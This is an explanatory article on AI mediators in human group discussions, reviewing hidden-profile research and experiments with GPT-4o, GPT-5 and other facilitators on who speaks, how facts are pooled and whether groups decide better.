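# AI mediators in human groups: how they change who speaks and what is decided

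## What AI mediators do in groups and how their effects are measured

An AI mediator is a computer system that intervenes in communication within a human group. Most current ones run on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Such a model can follow a written discussion and add messages to it. Researchers study how AI mediators affect a group's discussion and its decision.

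Suppose a housing cooperative's roof committee is choosing between two contractors, A and B. Its three members, Ruth, Omar and Helen, discuss the choice in a group chat that includes an AI mediator. After ten minutes, Ruth has written eight messages, Omar five and Helen two. The mediator asks Helen by name what she found out about the two firms. After she answers, it summarizes the points for each contractor. Near the end, it proposes wording for the minutes, "The committee recommends contractor B, subject to a written guarantee," and asks whether all three can accept it. Any of these moves could change the outcome. For example, Helen may share something that should change the decision, but the summary may leave it out.

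If Ruth alone had asked a chatbot to help argue her case, she would have been using a user-serving AI, which is built to satisfy the person instructing it. A group-serving AI has to serve Ruth, Omar and Helen together, under a stated rule for handling their conflicts.

People tried to improve group discussion with structured procedures and software long before language models. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) described trials of the Delphi method at RAND, an American research institute. In this method, members give their opinions anonymously, see a statistical summary of everyone's answers, and then answer again over several rounds. Group decision support systems followed, combining communication software with decision aids. *A Foundation for the Study of Group Decision Support Systems* (DeSanctis and Gallupe, 1987) sorted them into three levels by how far they intervened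 in the decision process. Few people expected such software to run the meeting. Phillips and Phillips wrote in 1993 that the key functions of a facilitator "cannot, of course, be carried out by computers" (quoted in Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026, *Bringing Everyone to the Table*). *Meeting Mediator* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2008) gave members badges that tracked their speech and phones that displayed the balance of the conversation, but left it to the members to act on what they saw.

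### Roles, and the line between process and content

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the AI systems that researchers have built for group discussion into four roles. A moderating system enforces the limits of a conversation, for example by filtering abuse or stopping drift from the topic. A facilitating system keeps the discussion moving by managing turns, prompting quiet members and holding the group to its goal. A mediating system, in the paper's narrower sense of the word, reframes what members say to reduce misunderstanding between them, or helps them toward a consensus. A debating system contributes its own opinions or asks questions that challenge the view the group is settling on. "AI mediator" as a general term covers all four roles, and one system can move between them within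 minutes. The roof committee's mediator was facilitating when it prompted Helen and mediating when it drafted the minutes.

*Evaluation and Facilitation of Online Discussions in the LLM Era* (Korre, Tsirmpas and colleagues, 2025) found that computer scientists tend to use "moderation" to mean flagging or removing posts, while social scientists prefer "facilitation" and mean a wider range of active help. It found no agreed taxonomy of facilitators' moves. Researchers also disagree about when a facilitator should step in. One definition of the right moment is when the discussion would otherwise derail or escalate, and another is when a professional facilitator would have intervened. *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (2026) points out that the first definition is hard to apply to successful interventions, because the discussion then goes smoothly and nothing in the record shows that the group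 needed help. Needless interventions can also make an online discussion more hostile.

Whatever the mediator's role, its interventions can address process or content. A process intervention, such as timekeeping, changes how a group talks without adding an opinion or fact about the choice. A content intervention adds an argument, a fact or a recommendation. *Meeting Facilitation* (Miranda and Bostrom, 1999), which predates AI mediators, found that process facilitation improved meeting processes, a term that included participation, conflict and relationships among members, while content facilitation made them worse.

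The line between process and content is hard to hold in practice. A recap adds no new facts, but whoever writes it chooses which facts to repeat. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) describes its facilitator, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, as intervening only on process because it did not have the correct answer. But the facilitator also put forward an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing, and an argument for an alternative is content even if the facilitator doesn't have the correct answer. Avoiding content does not make a facilitator neutral either. *Facilitator Influence in Group Support Systems*, a 1998 article on computer-supported meetings, warned that human facilitators may have agendas of their own.

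### What goes wrong in groups

Uneven participation is the easiest failure to see. Some members make less effort in a group than they would alone, which psychologists call social loafing. Some are anxious about speaking, and others have no chance to speak because a few people do most of the talking. How much this harms the decision depends on what the silent members know. If they would only have repeated what others said, their silence makes little difference to it.

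Silence and agreement can also hide dissent. Compliance means agreeing in public while disagreeing in private. Lee and colleagues, drawing on older social psychology, describe it as a way of coping with power, in which people go along to avoid trouble or earn a reward. It is most likely when one person faces a large majority or a junior member faces senior ones. Groupthink occurs when a group's wish for consensus overrides critical evaluation of the alternatives. Compliance contributes to groupthink because every doubt a member withholds makes the consensus look firmer than it is. But a group can also agree too early without anyone hiding doubts, because its members liked the same option at the start and never examined the others. The traditional remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate, a member assigned to argue against the prevailing view. Lee and colleagues note that appointed advocates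 often do not believe what they argue, may suffer socially for arguing it, and cannot voice objections that a silent member has never expressed.

Group polarization is the tendency of discussion to push members further in the direction they already lean. Early work asked whether groups take more risk than individuals, and five decades of studies gave mixed answers. *A meta-analysis of whether groups make more risky or more cautious decisions*, which pooled 33 articles, found an overall tendency toward risk. Sharing information can be enough to polarize a group. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) give the example of three people choosing between option A, which has seven arguments in its favor, and option B, which has four. Everyone knows all four arguments for B and the same four for A, and each person also knows a different fifth argument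 for A. Each therefore starts with a weak preference for A, by five arguments to four. If they tell each other everything, they end with a stronger preference, by seven to four. Polarization is a fault when repetition or social pressure causes it, but here the members have become better informed, and a mediator that drew out more facts would polarize them further.

### A small hidden profile

If the facts are spread differently, a full exchange should reverse the group's opinion. Suppose contractor A has six merits and contractor B has three, all equally important. All three committee members know B's merits, but each of A's merits is known to only one member.

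| Member | Merits of A known | Merits of B known | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 2 | 3 | B |
| Omar | 2 (different ones) | 3 (the same) | B |
| Helen | 2 (different again) | 3 (the same) | B |
| All three together | 6 | 3 | A |

This is a hidden profile: the best option shows only when members combine facts that each holds alone. A vote at the start would be unanimous for B. Yet the committee does not need a complete exchange to escape. If Helen reports her two facts, Ruth and Omar each know four merits of A against three of B, and A has a majority. (Helen, who has learned nothing new, still counts two against three.)

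Stasser and Titus proposed that groups can miss such information because discussion samples from what members know, and two biases shape the sample. First, a fact that three people know has three chances of coming up. If each member mentions any fact they know with a probability of 0.3, independently of the others, a given merit of B, which all three know, comes up with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66. A given merit of A, which only one member knows, comes up with probability 0.3. Second, members tend to recall and argue for what supports their current preference, here B, which further lowers the chances that A's merits come up.

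They tested the idea on university students, who met in groups of four to choose among three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and each rival had four. When every student read all the information, 83% of the 18 groups chose A. When each student saw only two of A's eight good points, 18% of 38 groups chose A, even though the instructions had warned everyone that other members might have different information. In the groups where the partial descriptions all favored B, the share of students who privately preferred B rose from 61% to 75% during discussion. All seven groups that chose A with scattered information included at least two members who had favored A from the start, so discussion had hardly ever uncovered the better candidate.

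The finding has held up. Lu, Yuan and McLeod's meta-analysis of 65 hidden profile studies found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts were divided among members than when every member had all of them, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* (Sharika, Thaikkandi and colleagues, 2024). It also found a correlation of 0.56 between how much unique information a group pooled and how well it decided, according to *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021). In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three chose which of two professors should win a teaching award. They focused on shared facts, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

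There is good evidence that a mediator must do more than bring out all the facts. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm* (Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, 2003), participants read their own partial information and then, instead of joining a live group, read the record of a discussion in which every fact came out. They still hardly ever found the best option. People appear to discount facts that contradict a preference they have already formed. Knowing what others prefer makes them even less likely to find the best option. In an experiment by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt that Nicholson and colleagues review, 61% of participants solved the problem when they knew nothing of the other members' preferences, and 28% when they did. Face-to-face groups solved it 40% of the time if they exchanged facts before preferences, and 7% of the time in the opposite order.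 A facilitator that opens a meeting by asking everyone for their favorite could therefore seriously harm the group's decision, even though the procedure is fair.

### Measuring who speaks

Participation equality is how evenly turns, words or new facts are spread across members. A common measure is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. The roof committee's members took eight, five and two turns, so the differences between each pair are 3, 6 and 3, which add up to 12. Dividing this by the number of members times the total number of turns (3 × 15 = 45) gives a coefficient of about 0.27. Perfect equality gives 0. If Ruth had taken all fifteen turns, the coefficient would be 0.67, the maximum for a group of three. The maximum for a group of five is 0.8, so comparisons between groups of different sizes need care.

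The choice of what to count matters as much as the choice of formula. In the 2008 badge study, 18 groups had the phone display and 19 did not. Members with the display talked over one another 32% of the time, compared with 50% for those without it. The number of turns they took per minute barely differed, so a study that counted only turns would have reported no effect.

Equal turns also need not mean equal influence. Ruth, Omar and Helen could take five turns each, for a Gini coefficient of 0, and spend all fifteen on the three merits of B. Korre and colleagues note that higher-status speakers can control the flow of a discussion, and that lower-status members imitate their language more than the reverse. Listeners rate a partner as more competent when the partner tells them things that confirm what they already think, so a member with an unwelcome fact starts at a disadvantage however long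 they speak. In the 25 of Stasser and Titus's groups that began with three members against one, the lone member's candidate never won.

### Four kinds of outcome

A study of an AI mediator can measure who speaks, what the group decides, how good the decision is, and how members feel about it. Researchers measure who speaks by counting each member's contributions in the transcript. To learn whether a mediator changed what groups decide, they compare those groups' choices with the choices of similar groups that had no mediator, ideally assigning groups at random. Private questionnaires before and after the discussion help here, because researchers can't tell from a show of hands whether members agree with a decision or are just going along with it.

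Decision quality is harder to measure, because someone has to know the right answer. Hidden profile tasks are popular because the experimenter builds that answer in. Even so, Stasser and Titus used "best" to mean only the candidate whom the group's combined information favored. The roof committee has no known right answer to compare its choice with, and may not learn for ten years whether it chose well. In such cases a researcher can show that a mediator changed the choice, but will struggle to show that the change was an improvement.

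Researchers measure members' feelings with surveys, which may ask about satisfaction, felt inclusion (whether members believe everyone was heard) or psychological safety (the sense that speaking up will not be punished). An improvement on one measure does not guarantee an improvement on another. In Miranda and Bostrom's meetings, better processes made people much more satisfied but did not change the quality of their decisions. Alsobay and colleagues found that groups shared more facts with a facilitator that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o but made no better choices, while Córdova and colleagues did find more correct choices. One outcome can also improve while another worsens. In a study of human devil's advocates by Waddell, Roberto and Yoon, which Nicholson and colleagues describe, groups that used devil's advocates made better decisions but reported more personal friction.

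## Prompting quiet members: who speaks and how much

A facilitator that prompts quiet members must decide who is quiet, when to step in, and whether the whole group should see the message. Researchers have tried very different methods. Some brought more people into the discussion, while others seem to have made quiet members withdraw.

### Choosing whom to prompt

The simplest way to identify quiet members is to count what each person writes. In *How Should the Agent Communicate to the Group?*, Do, Kong and colleagues (2022) tested a chat agent that followed fixed rules and used no language model. Every six minutes, it counted each member's messages and distinct words, converted both counts into z-scores (the number of standard deviations above or below the group's average), and prompted whoever had the lowest score on either count.

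In the roof committee, Helen has sent two messages, Ruth eight and Omar five, so Helen's z-score for messages is about −1.2. But if Helen and Ruth have each used 60 different words and Omar only 30, Omar's z-score for words is about −1.4, and the agent would ask him, rather than Helen, to elaborate. It would also pick someone even in a group whose members contributed almost equally, because someone always has the lowest score.

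A language model can read the discussion instead of counting words. For each message from their GPT-4o facilitator, Alsobay and colleagues gave the model the full transcript with times, a list of the members, and the time remaining. They told it to make sure that everyone was heard from and shared what they knew, and then to keep track of pros and cons, but they gave it no formula for quietness. Córdova and colleagues gave more specific instructions to their GPT-5 facilitator, which did raise the number of correct choices. It had to choose a member who had not contributed "meaningfully" in the latest messages, for example one who had said nothing about certain features of the options, and to leave alone anyone who recently had. Such a rule could pass over Helen if her two messages contained the crucial facts. However, nobody can recompute a model's judgment of what is meaningful the way they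 could a word count.

### Schedules, triggers and speaking queues

The GPT-4o facilitator posted every 90 seconds during a ten-minute discussion, unless nobody had written since its last message, and replied whenever a member tagged it. A fixed schedule gives every group about the same amount of facilitation, which suits an experiment, but it doesn't adapt to how the conversation is going. Some participants complained of repetitive messages and of feeling rushed.

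A mediator can use a fixed rule to decide when to intervene. Houtti, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Observe, Ask, Intervene*, built a "virtual co-host" for video meetings that recorded everyone's speaking time second by second. After eight minutes, it acted if anyone other than the host had spoken for more than twice or less than half the average time. At the halfway point it acted regardless, because the researchers wanted to see how people reacted. Rather than telling anyone to speak, it privately asked the below-average speakers whether they had felt able to express themselves, whether other members' behavior had inhibited them, and whether they wanted to pass anything on to the host anonymously. It sent the host advice and a chart of speaking times only if someone reported a problem. If the problem was other members' behavior, it also advised the most talkative member to let others contribute.

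A speaking queue controls when each member can talk. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes the queue on Stanford's Online Deliberation Platform, where an automated moderator runs video discussions for groups of about 8 to 15 people. Members stay muted until they click a button to request a turn, and if someone else is speaking, they join a queue that everyone can see. A turn lasts up to 45 seconds by default, and a speaker who wants another goes to the back of the queue. Anyone can interrupt for 15 seconds, for example to report a sound problem. After early tests, the designers preferred this first-come queue to a weighted one, which was slightly more equitable but less transparent. The first-come queue limits monologues and protects hesitant speakers from being talked over. However, it doesn't help members who never press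 the button, and those who press it constantly still get more turns.

The platform therefore privately prompts any member who has been silent for about three minutes, and prompts everyone if the whole room has been silent for 20 seconds. Three minutes is a short limit for groups of this size. If ten people took 45-second turns in strict rotation, each would wait almost seven minutes between turns, so the timer would run out even for members who were speaking their equal share. Some of the prompts also quote whichever argument in the briefing material the group has discussed least, so they intervene in what the group discusses as well as who speaks, even though people vetted the arguments beforehand.

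*Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* (2024) describes a way to check whether such prompts work. Since 2022, the platform has skipped a random share of them, typically 15%. Researchers can therefore account for people who would have spoken anyway by comparing members who received a prompt with members who had been silent for just as long and received none.

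### The GPT-4o experiment with 281 groups

The best evidence that a language model can draw out quiet members comes from Alsobay and colleagues at Microsoft Research. They recruited 1,475 people through the research platform Prolific and formed 281 groups of five decision makers. Each group had ten minutes of text chat to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. In this hidden profile task, the full set of 30 facts clearly favored one city, Eldoron, but each member saw about half of them, chosen so that another city looked best.

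The researchers randomly assigned groups to four conditions. Some groups had no facilitation. Others saw a single message at the start saying that people might have different information and should encourage everyone to share it. The rest had either a human facilitator, who was a sixth participant, or an AI facilitator, which was an August 2024 version of GPT-4o that newer models have long surpassed. Human and AI facilitators received the same core instructions, and neither knew any facts about the cities.

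| Condition | Groups | Distinct facts shared, compared with no facilitation | Groups in which every member added a new fact | Groups that chose the best city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No facilitation | 70 | – | 39% | 31% |
| One message at the start | 71 | +1.3 (not significant) | 44% | 21% |
| Human facilitator | 70 | +0.4 (not significant) | 47% | 30% |
| GPT-4o facilitator | 70 | +2.9 | 61% | 23% |

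The researchers preregistered only the comparisons of how many facts groups shared, recording in advance what they would test and how. Groups with GPT-4o shared significantly more facts than groups in each of the other three conditions, including 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. The other results are exploratory and so less certain. The four conditions differed in how often every member added a new fact, but the difference was only just significant (p = 0.044). The differences in how many groups chose the best city could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.42), so the experiment is not good evidence that GPT-4o made decisions better or worse.

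Participation can become more equal because silent members start to contribute or because talkative ones hold back. In this experiment, the former seems to have happened. The smallest number of new facts from any one member rose by 0.41 on average compared with unfacilitated groups, while the largest number did not change significantly. Among groups in which everyone added at least one fact, the smallest contribution was similar in all four conditions. This suggests that GPT-4o got something from members who would otherwise have added nothing, rather than getting more from the least active of those who were already contributing. ("Silent" here means adding no new facts. The researchers excluded any group in which someone sent no messages at all.)

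But the least active members can't account for most of the extra facts. Only one person can be the first to mention a given fact, so the five members' new facts add up to the group's total. If the most active member added no more than before, and the least active added 0.41 more, then the three members in between must have supplied about 2.5 of the extra 2.9 facts. Some of those three may also have otherwise added nothing, since a group can have several silent members. Others probably just shared a little more. The most active members may also have added slightly more, but too little for the experiment to detect.

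On average, GPT-4o addressed a member directly in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for human facilitators. It wrote lines such as "Red, we haven't heard from you" (members used colors as names). GPT-4o did this at least once in every group, while almost a quarter of the human facilitators never did. Calling on people is a plausible reason for the gain in facts. However, GPT-4o also wrote longer messages, averaging 79 words against nine, and members rated it as better at summarizing. The experiment did not vary these features separately, so it can't show which of them mattered. The human facilitators were ordinary participants following short instructions, so the experiment also can't show how GPT-4o compares with professionals.

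Measured participation improved in groups facilitated by GPT-4o, but their members did not report being detectably more able to contribute or influence the decision than members of unfacilitated groups. These ratings were already high in every condition. Members also found GPT-4o more distracting than a human facilitator. One said it had reminded them to start sharing, while another felt pressured and singled out.

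### Public and private prompts

GPT-4o named people in front of the whole group. The 2022 experiment by Do and colleagues, which predates facilitators based on large language models, suggests this can backfire. Forty-two groups of three to six people spent 30 minutes writing an advertising slogan for a bake sale. In four conditions, the agent's message either named the least active member or addressed everyone, and was either public or visible only to the recipient. In a fifth, the agent privately asked the most active member to involve the least active one. A control condition used a general statement about the value of balanced participation.

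The researchers measured balance with the Gini coefficient, after weighting each message by its quality. The coefficient averaged 0.15 in the control groups, 0.19 when the agent named someone publicly, 0.11 when it named someone privately, and 0.10 when it sent public messages to everyone. Twenty participants in the public naming condition said that people could feel embarrassed and withdraw. Some named members responded to the prompt and then retreated from the discussion. People found private messages easy to ignore. None of the strategies produced better slogans.

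Each condition had only seven groups, so these results are fragile. The groups with public naming also varied much more than those with private naming, so a few awkward conversations may explain much of the difference.

The two experiments conflict less than they appear to, because they measured participation differently. Alsobay and colleagues counted a member as participating after they shared one new fact, so someone who answered a public prompt once and then withdrew would still have counted. Do and colleagues measured how balanced the whole discussion was. The tasks may also matter, since members choosing a city could report facts from their screens, while members writing a slogan had to think of something clever in front of strangers.

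Participants found it less embarrassing and less intrusive when the agent asked the most active member to help draw out quiet members than when it named the quiet members publicly. Many helpers replaced the agent's stock wording with a more natural question. But participation was not significantly more balanced, partly because some helpers ignored the request. A few felt awkward about being chosen as a leader.

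Private prompts need to appear where people will notice them. In pilot tests, Do and colleagues put them in a separate chat room, but many participants did not see them until the end, so the final version placed them in the group chat with a "private" label. Microsoft's *Send and receive targeted messages in group conversations* describes a similar feature of Teams, still in developer preview, that lets an AI agent message one member inside a group or meeting chat without the others seeing.

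### Feedback on effort can backfire

Software can show everyone how much each person is contributing and leave them to adjust, instead of asking quiet members to speak. In *Using Digital Nudges to Enhance Collective Intelligence in Online Collaboration* (2024), Gupta, Kim and colleagues tested this and three other automated prompts. According to a summary by Carnegie Mellon University, they assigned more than 500 online workers to nearly 170 temporary groups. Live feedback on each member's relative effort reduced the group's total effort. A prompt to discuss members' skills and how to use them improved the groups' collective intelligence, their ability to work together across tasks. A prompt to discuss how to divide the work had no effect, and a more elaborate prompt to assign tasks, resolve conflicts and check off finished work led to weaker strategies.

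McDonald, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) later found a similar problem in teams of four working on an online search-and-rescue task. Showing teams live measures of their effort, use of skills and coordination changed how they behaved but did not improve their performance. In a second experiment, teams saw only the measure of effort, which earlier research had linked most strongly to success. They performed worse than teams with no feedback, because they concentrated on effort and neglected coordination.

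Both studies show the danger of treating a measure of participation as a target. If the roof committee could see a live chart of messages per person, Helen could even out the bars by writing "I agree" six times, without contributing anything new. Neither study tested an AI that asks quiet people for their views, so they don't show that such prompts are harmful.

### Spoken and video meetings

In a text chat, several people can type at once, so a quiet member can contribute without anyone else stopping. In a spoken meeting of fixed length, more time for one member usually means less for the others. A facilitator may therefore also have to influence the talkative members, which has proved difficult.

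Houtti and colleagues tested their virtual co-host in 2025 with 68 people in 12 groups, seven of which had the co-host. Each group spent 30 minutes ranking items for survival at sea. The co-host privately told the most talkative members to let others contribute more, but those members explained the criticism away, and so did the hosts. An automated agent can deliver awkward feedback without causing a quarrel, but people feel little social pressure to act on it. Members still rated meetings with the co-host as better, though this comparison is only suggestive because the researchers adjusted some group assignments by hand to keep the conditions balanced.

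They designed their next system to make the feedback harder to dismiss. In *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams*, Houtti, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to run an agent called Emily. After a video meeting, Emily privately asked each member for feedback on the others and passed it on anonymously if the member approved the wording. Before the next meeting, it asked the recipient to adopt a goal based on the feedback, such as leaving more room for others, and then to recall a time they had failed to meet it. Psychologists call this the induced hypocrisy procedure, which works by making people notice a gap between their values and their behavior.

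In a laboratory study with 28 people in seven groups of colleagues, Emily made speaking times more balanced and improved the quality of meetings. The results were less encouraging when ten people at a small consulting firm used Emily in their regular meetings. They could not judge how credible anonymous feedback was and did not want to disturb their teams' hierarchy, so they used Emily for private reflection instead of sending one another feedback.

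Other designers try to avoid explicit feedback. *FairTalk* (2025) presents a video-call system that predicts which listeners want to speak and draws attention to them by imitating the movements people make before taking a turn. If the predictions are right, this could help someone waiting for a gap in the conversation without pressuring people who have nothing to say. However, the system is meant to influence people without their conscious effort, which makes it harder for a group to notice a mistake or object to it.

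### Members with reasons to stay quiet

Low participation is not always a problem. A quiet member may be thinking, may agree with what others have said, or may know less about the subject. Houtti and colleagues define an inclusive meeting as one in which everyone can take part as much as they wish, so a meeting can be inclusive even if some people speak more than others.

Their 2025 study gives some idea of how often quiet people want help. In the first five meetings with the co-host, which had 29 participants, members' answers to its questions triggered an intervention only twice, once because of an input error. The researchers triggered one themselves in each of two further meetings to see how people would react. Some quiet members may have ignored the questions or preferred not to complain. But a system that treated low speaking time as proof of exclusion would probably have intervened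 far more often than these people wanted. Almost all interviewees preferred the co-host to ask before intervening.

A facilitator can prompt someone who is already engaged or overlook someone who needs encouragement. Reducing one of these errors tends to increase the other, so *To Err is AI* (Do, Kong and colleagues, 2023) advises designers to decide which matters more in their setting. The paper also suggests that an agent that often prompts people wrongly should try to repair the mistake in conversation. Asking privately also makes a mistake less harmful, since only one person sees it.

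How a quiet member responds to a prompt depends on why they are quiet. In the 2022 study, Do and colleagues suggested that public prompts may help people who are unmotivated or unaware of how little they have said. People who lack confidence or fear being judged may reply once to the same prompt and then fall silent again. Message counts and speaking time cannot distinguish between these cases.

Encouragement is least useful when speaking is risky. *Can You Say This for Me?* (2026) points out that displays and coaching still leave the quiet member to make a socially risky point in public. Suppose Helen distrusts contractor B, but Ruth's brother works there. If the mediator asks Helen in the group chat what she thinks of B, she can criticize B and offend Ruth, visibly refuse to answer, or say that B is fine. Saying that B is fine would raise her message count and make the committee's measured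 participation more equal, but she would be publicly supporting a contractor she distrusts.

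## Pooling scattered information: when facilitated groups decide better

A facilitator can get group members to mention more facts without getting them to use those facts when they decide. The GPT-4o facilitator that Alsobay and colleagues tested got groups to share more facts, but the groups' choices were no better. In November 2026, Córdova and colleagues reported that a GPT-5 facilitator raised the share of correct group decisions from about a third to more than half. The difference seems to have more to do with how groups used facts and reached agreement than with how many facts they shared.

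### Facts that groups shared but did not use

To see where their groups went wrong, Alsobay and colleagues added up the facts each group mentioned, counting 1 for a point in a city's favor, −1 for a point against it and 0 for a neutral fact. The best city scored highest in 60% of unfacilitated groups and 63% of groups with GPT-4o, but only 31% and 23% of groups, respectively, chose it. At least 40% of the groups with GPT-4o therefore mentioned facts that favored the best city overall but chose another. The facts that GPT-4o drew out made little difference to the scores, since 60% and 63% are too close to distinguish.

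Every member's own facts had initially favored another city, Myloria, and that early impression seems to have lasted. Each extra point for Myloria was associated with half the odds that a group would choose the best city over it. An extra point for the best city raised those odds by only about half, too little to offset a point for Myloria. However, nobody had told the groups to weigh all facts equally, so a group that cared most about the weather was not necessarily making a mistake.

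### How the GPT-5 facilitator decides when to act

The facilitator that Córdova and colleagues built checks the chat for new messages every 10 seconds. When it finds one, GPT-5 reads the conversation and scores three possible interventions from 0 to 100 by how much each would help at that moment:

- A summary scores higher if people are repeating themselves or discussing several things at once.
- A nudge scores higher if someone has been silent for the last eight to ten messages, or has spoken only in generalities.
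- A counterargument scores higher if everyone is agreeing quickly and nobody has raised an objection.

All three score lower if the facilitator has recently done the same thing. The facilitator stays silent unless the highest score is above 70, in which case GPT-5 writes a message of fewer than 75 words. If anyone has posted in the chat in the meantime, the system discards the message and starts over.

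Suppose Ruth and Omar agree on contractor B within two minutes. GPT-5 might score a summary at 40, a nudge to Helen at 65 and a counterargument at 85, so it would write a short case for contractor A. If Helen posts an objection before the facilitator's message is ready, the facilitator drops the message, and GPT-5 would probably score a counterargument much lower in the next round.

The scoring guide describes 60 to 70 as a moderate need and 80 to 100 as a strong one, so the threshold keeps the facilitator quiet most of the time. The researchers checked the threshold against pilot conversations but did not compare it with others. Discarding outdated messages might also keep the facilitator mostly silent in a chat faster than the experiment's, where the typical gap between messages was 14 seconds.

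In one version, a shared facilitator posted to the whole group. In the other, private facilitators each assisted one member, and only that member could see the messages. Neither version had information about how good the candidates were, but the shared facilitator's instructions listed which kinds of facts each member held, for example that one member knew about teaching and mentorship. Each private facilitator had this information only for its own member. In a real committee, a facilitator would usually have to discover who knows what.

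### The hiring experiment

The researchers recruited 414 people through Prolific and put them in 138 groups of three, with 46 groups in each condition. Each group chose one of three candidates for a faculty position. Each candidate was rated average, good or exceptional on ten attributes, and the instructions said the best candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings. All three members saw the ratings for four attributes, and each member also saw the ratings for two attributes that the others did not see. The table shows how many exceptional ratings each member could see at the start.

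| Member | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | A |
| Member 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | B |
| Member 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | C |
| All three together | 4 | 3 | 3 | A |

Member 3 will see that A is ahead once Member 1 reports the two exceptional ratings that only Member 1 knows. To see this, Member 2 needs to hear those two and the one that only Member 3 knows. The group can therefore agree based on the evidence alone only if members share all three of A's hidden strengths.

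After at least five minutes of text chat, members voted separately. All three chose the right candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without a facilitator (32.6%) and in 26 of the 46 groups with each version of the facilitator (56.5%). The odds of success were 2.69 times as high with each version as without a facilitator (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 6.28). Combining the two versions narrows the interval to 1.28 to 5.64, so the benefit is probably real but could be small or very large. The researchers excluded 48 other groups, mostly because someone never cast a final vote, which could bias the comparison if facilitation affected who finished.

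The two versions seem to have changed the discussion in different ways. Each of six ratings for the right candidate was initially known to only one member. Groups mentioned an average of 1.7 of these ratings without a facilitator, 1.9 with private facilitators and 2.3 with a shared one. Only the shared facilitator's increase was statistically significant. After adjusting for how much groups discussed, those with private facilitators repeated facts that everyone already knew roughly half as often as unfacilitated groups. A shared facilitator reduced this repetition by about 38%, which narrowly missed significance. Neither version made participation more equal, and the Gini coefficient for words was about 0.19 in all three conditions.

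Members rated the shared facilitator higher on all eight usability questions, and seven of the differences were significant. The largest difference, 0.56 points on a five-point scale, was in how much they felt they were collaborating with it. Some people with private facilitators disliked that each member was getting different messages. But members of all three kinds of group rated the discussion itself about equally well.

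### Better judgment or better agreement?

A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate. A two-to-one vote for the right candidate counted as a failure, just like a unanimous vote for a wrong one. A facilitator could therefore raise the success rate by helping groups agree, even if it did nothing to improve their judgment.

Córdova and colleagues do not report how many groups agreed on a wrong candidate, but the number can be calculated from their other results. The odds of a unanimous vote were 4.11 times the baseline with private facilitators and 4.75 times the baseline with a shared one. With 46 groups per condition, these ratios fit only if 23 groups were unanimous in the baseline condition, 37 with private facilitators and 38 with a shared one. Subtracting the correct groups from each count gives the number that were unanimously wrong.

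| Outcome | No facilitator | Private facilitators | Shared facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three chose the right candidate | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| All three chose the same wrong candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Members split | 23 | 9 | 8 |
| Unanimous groups that were right | 65% | 70% | 68% |

Half of the unfacilitated groups were unanimous, and 65% of those were right, which gives a success rate of 33%. With a facilitator of either kind, 82% were unanimous and 69% of those were right, which gives 57%. If the facilitators had raised only the rate of agreement, and unanimous groups had still been right 65% of the time, the success rate would have been 53%. More frequent agreement could account for about 21 of the 24 percentage points gained, and better judgment for the other 3 or so.

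This calculation may understate the improvement in judgment. Groups that agree only with help may have the hardest disagreements, so getting 65% of them right would be an achievement. The additional agreement was also much more accurate than chance. Private facilitators produced 14 more unanimous groups than no facilitator did, and 11 of those 14 were right. If they had chosen randomly among the three candidates, about five would have been right.

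The result could be very different under majority rule. If 11 of the 23 split groups without a facilitator had two votes for the right candidate, a majority vote would also have given the groups without a facilitator 26 correct decisions. The facilitated groups would then have been ahead only by the number of their own split groups that had two votes for the right candidate. For a jury that must be unanimous, helping people agree is valuable in itself. The roof committee could take a vote, so it might gain much less from a facilitator. With one, it would also face a somewhat higher risk of agreeing on the wrong contractor, if the rise from 8 unanimously wrong groups to 11 and 12 is more than chance.

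Some experiments do not try to separate agreement from good judgment. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tested facilitators running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In its most recent trial, 154 groups of three each held three conversations. In one, the group succeeded if it agreed on which charity should receive a donation. Agreement is a reasonable goal for that task, since no charity is the correct answer, but it does not show whether a facilitator helps groups find the correct answer when there is one. The study also had no groups without a facilitator.

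### How much the extra facts helped

Córdova and colleagues checked what each member could have concluded by the end of the chat from their own facts and everything the group had mentioned. In 15 unfacilitated groups, 12 with private facilitators and 19 with a shared one, all three members had enough information to see that A had the most exceptional ratings. A won a unanimous vote in 9 of the 15 unfacilitated groups, 10 of the 12 with private facilitators and 13 of the 19 with a shared one. So 40% of these unfacilitated groups failed even though every member could have worked out the answer.

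These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the extra information helped. If groups with the shared facilitator had brought out the same facts but been only as likely as unfacilitated groups with similar information to reach a unanimous correct vote, about 16 or 17 of them would have succeeded. In fact 26 did, compared with 15 unfacilitated groups. The same calculation gives about 15 for groups with private facilitators. By this estimate, nearly all of the gain came after the facts were in the chat, when members had to weigh them and agree.

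The estimate is uncertain because it relies on very small numbers, in one case only three groups. It also can't distinguish members who weighed the evidence better from those who went along with the others. Some of the successes were probably luck, because in 6 of the 52 successful groups with facilitators, no member had enough information to see that A was ahead.

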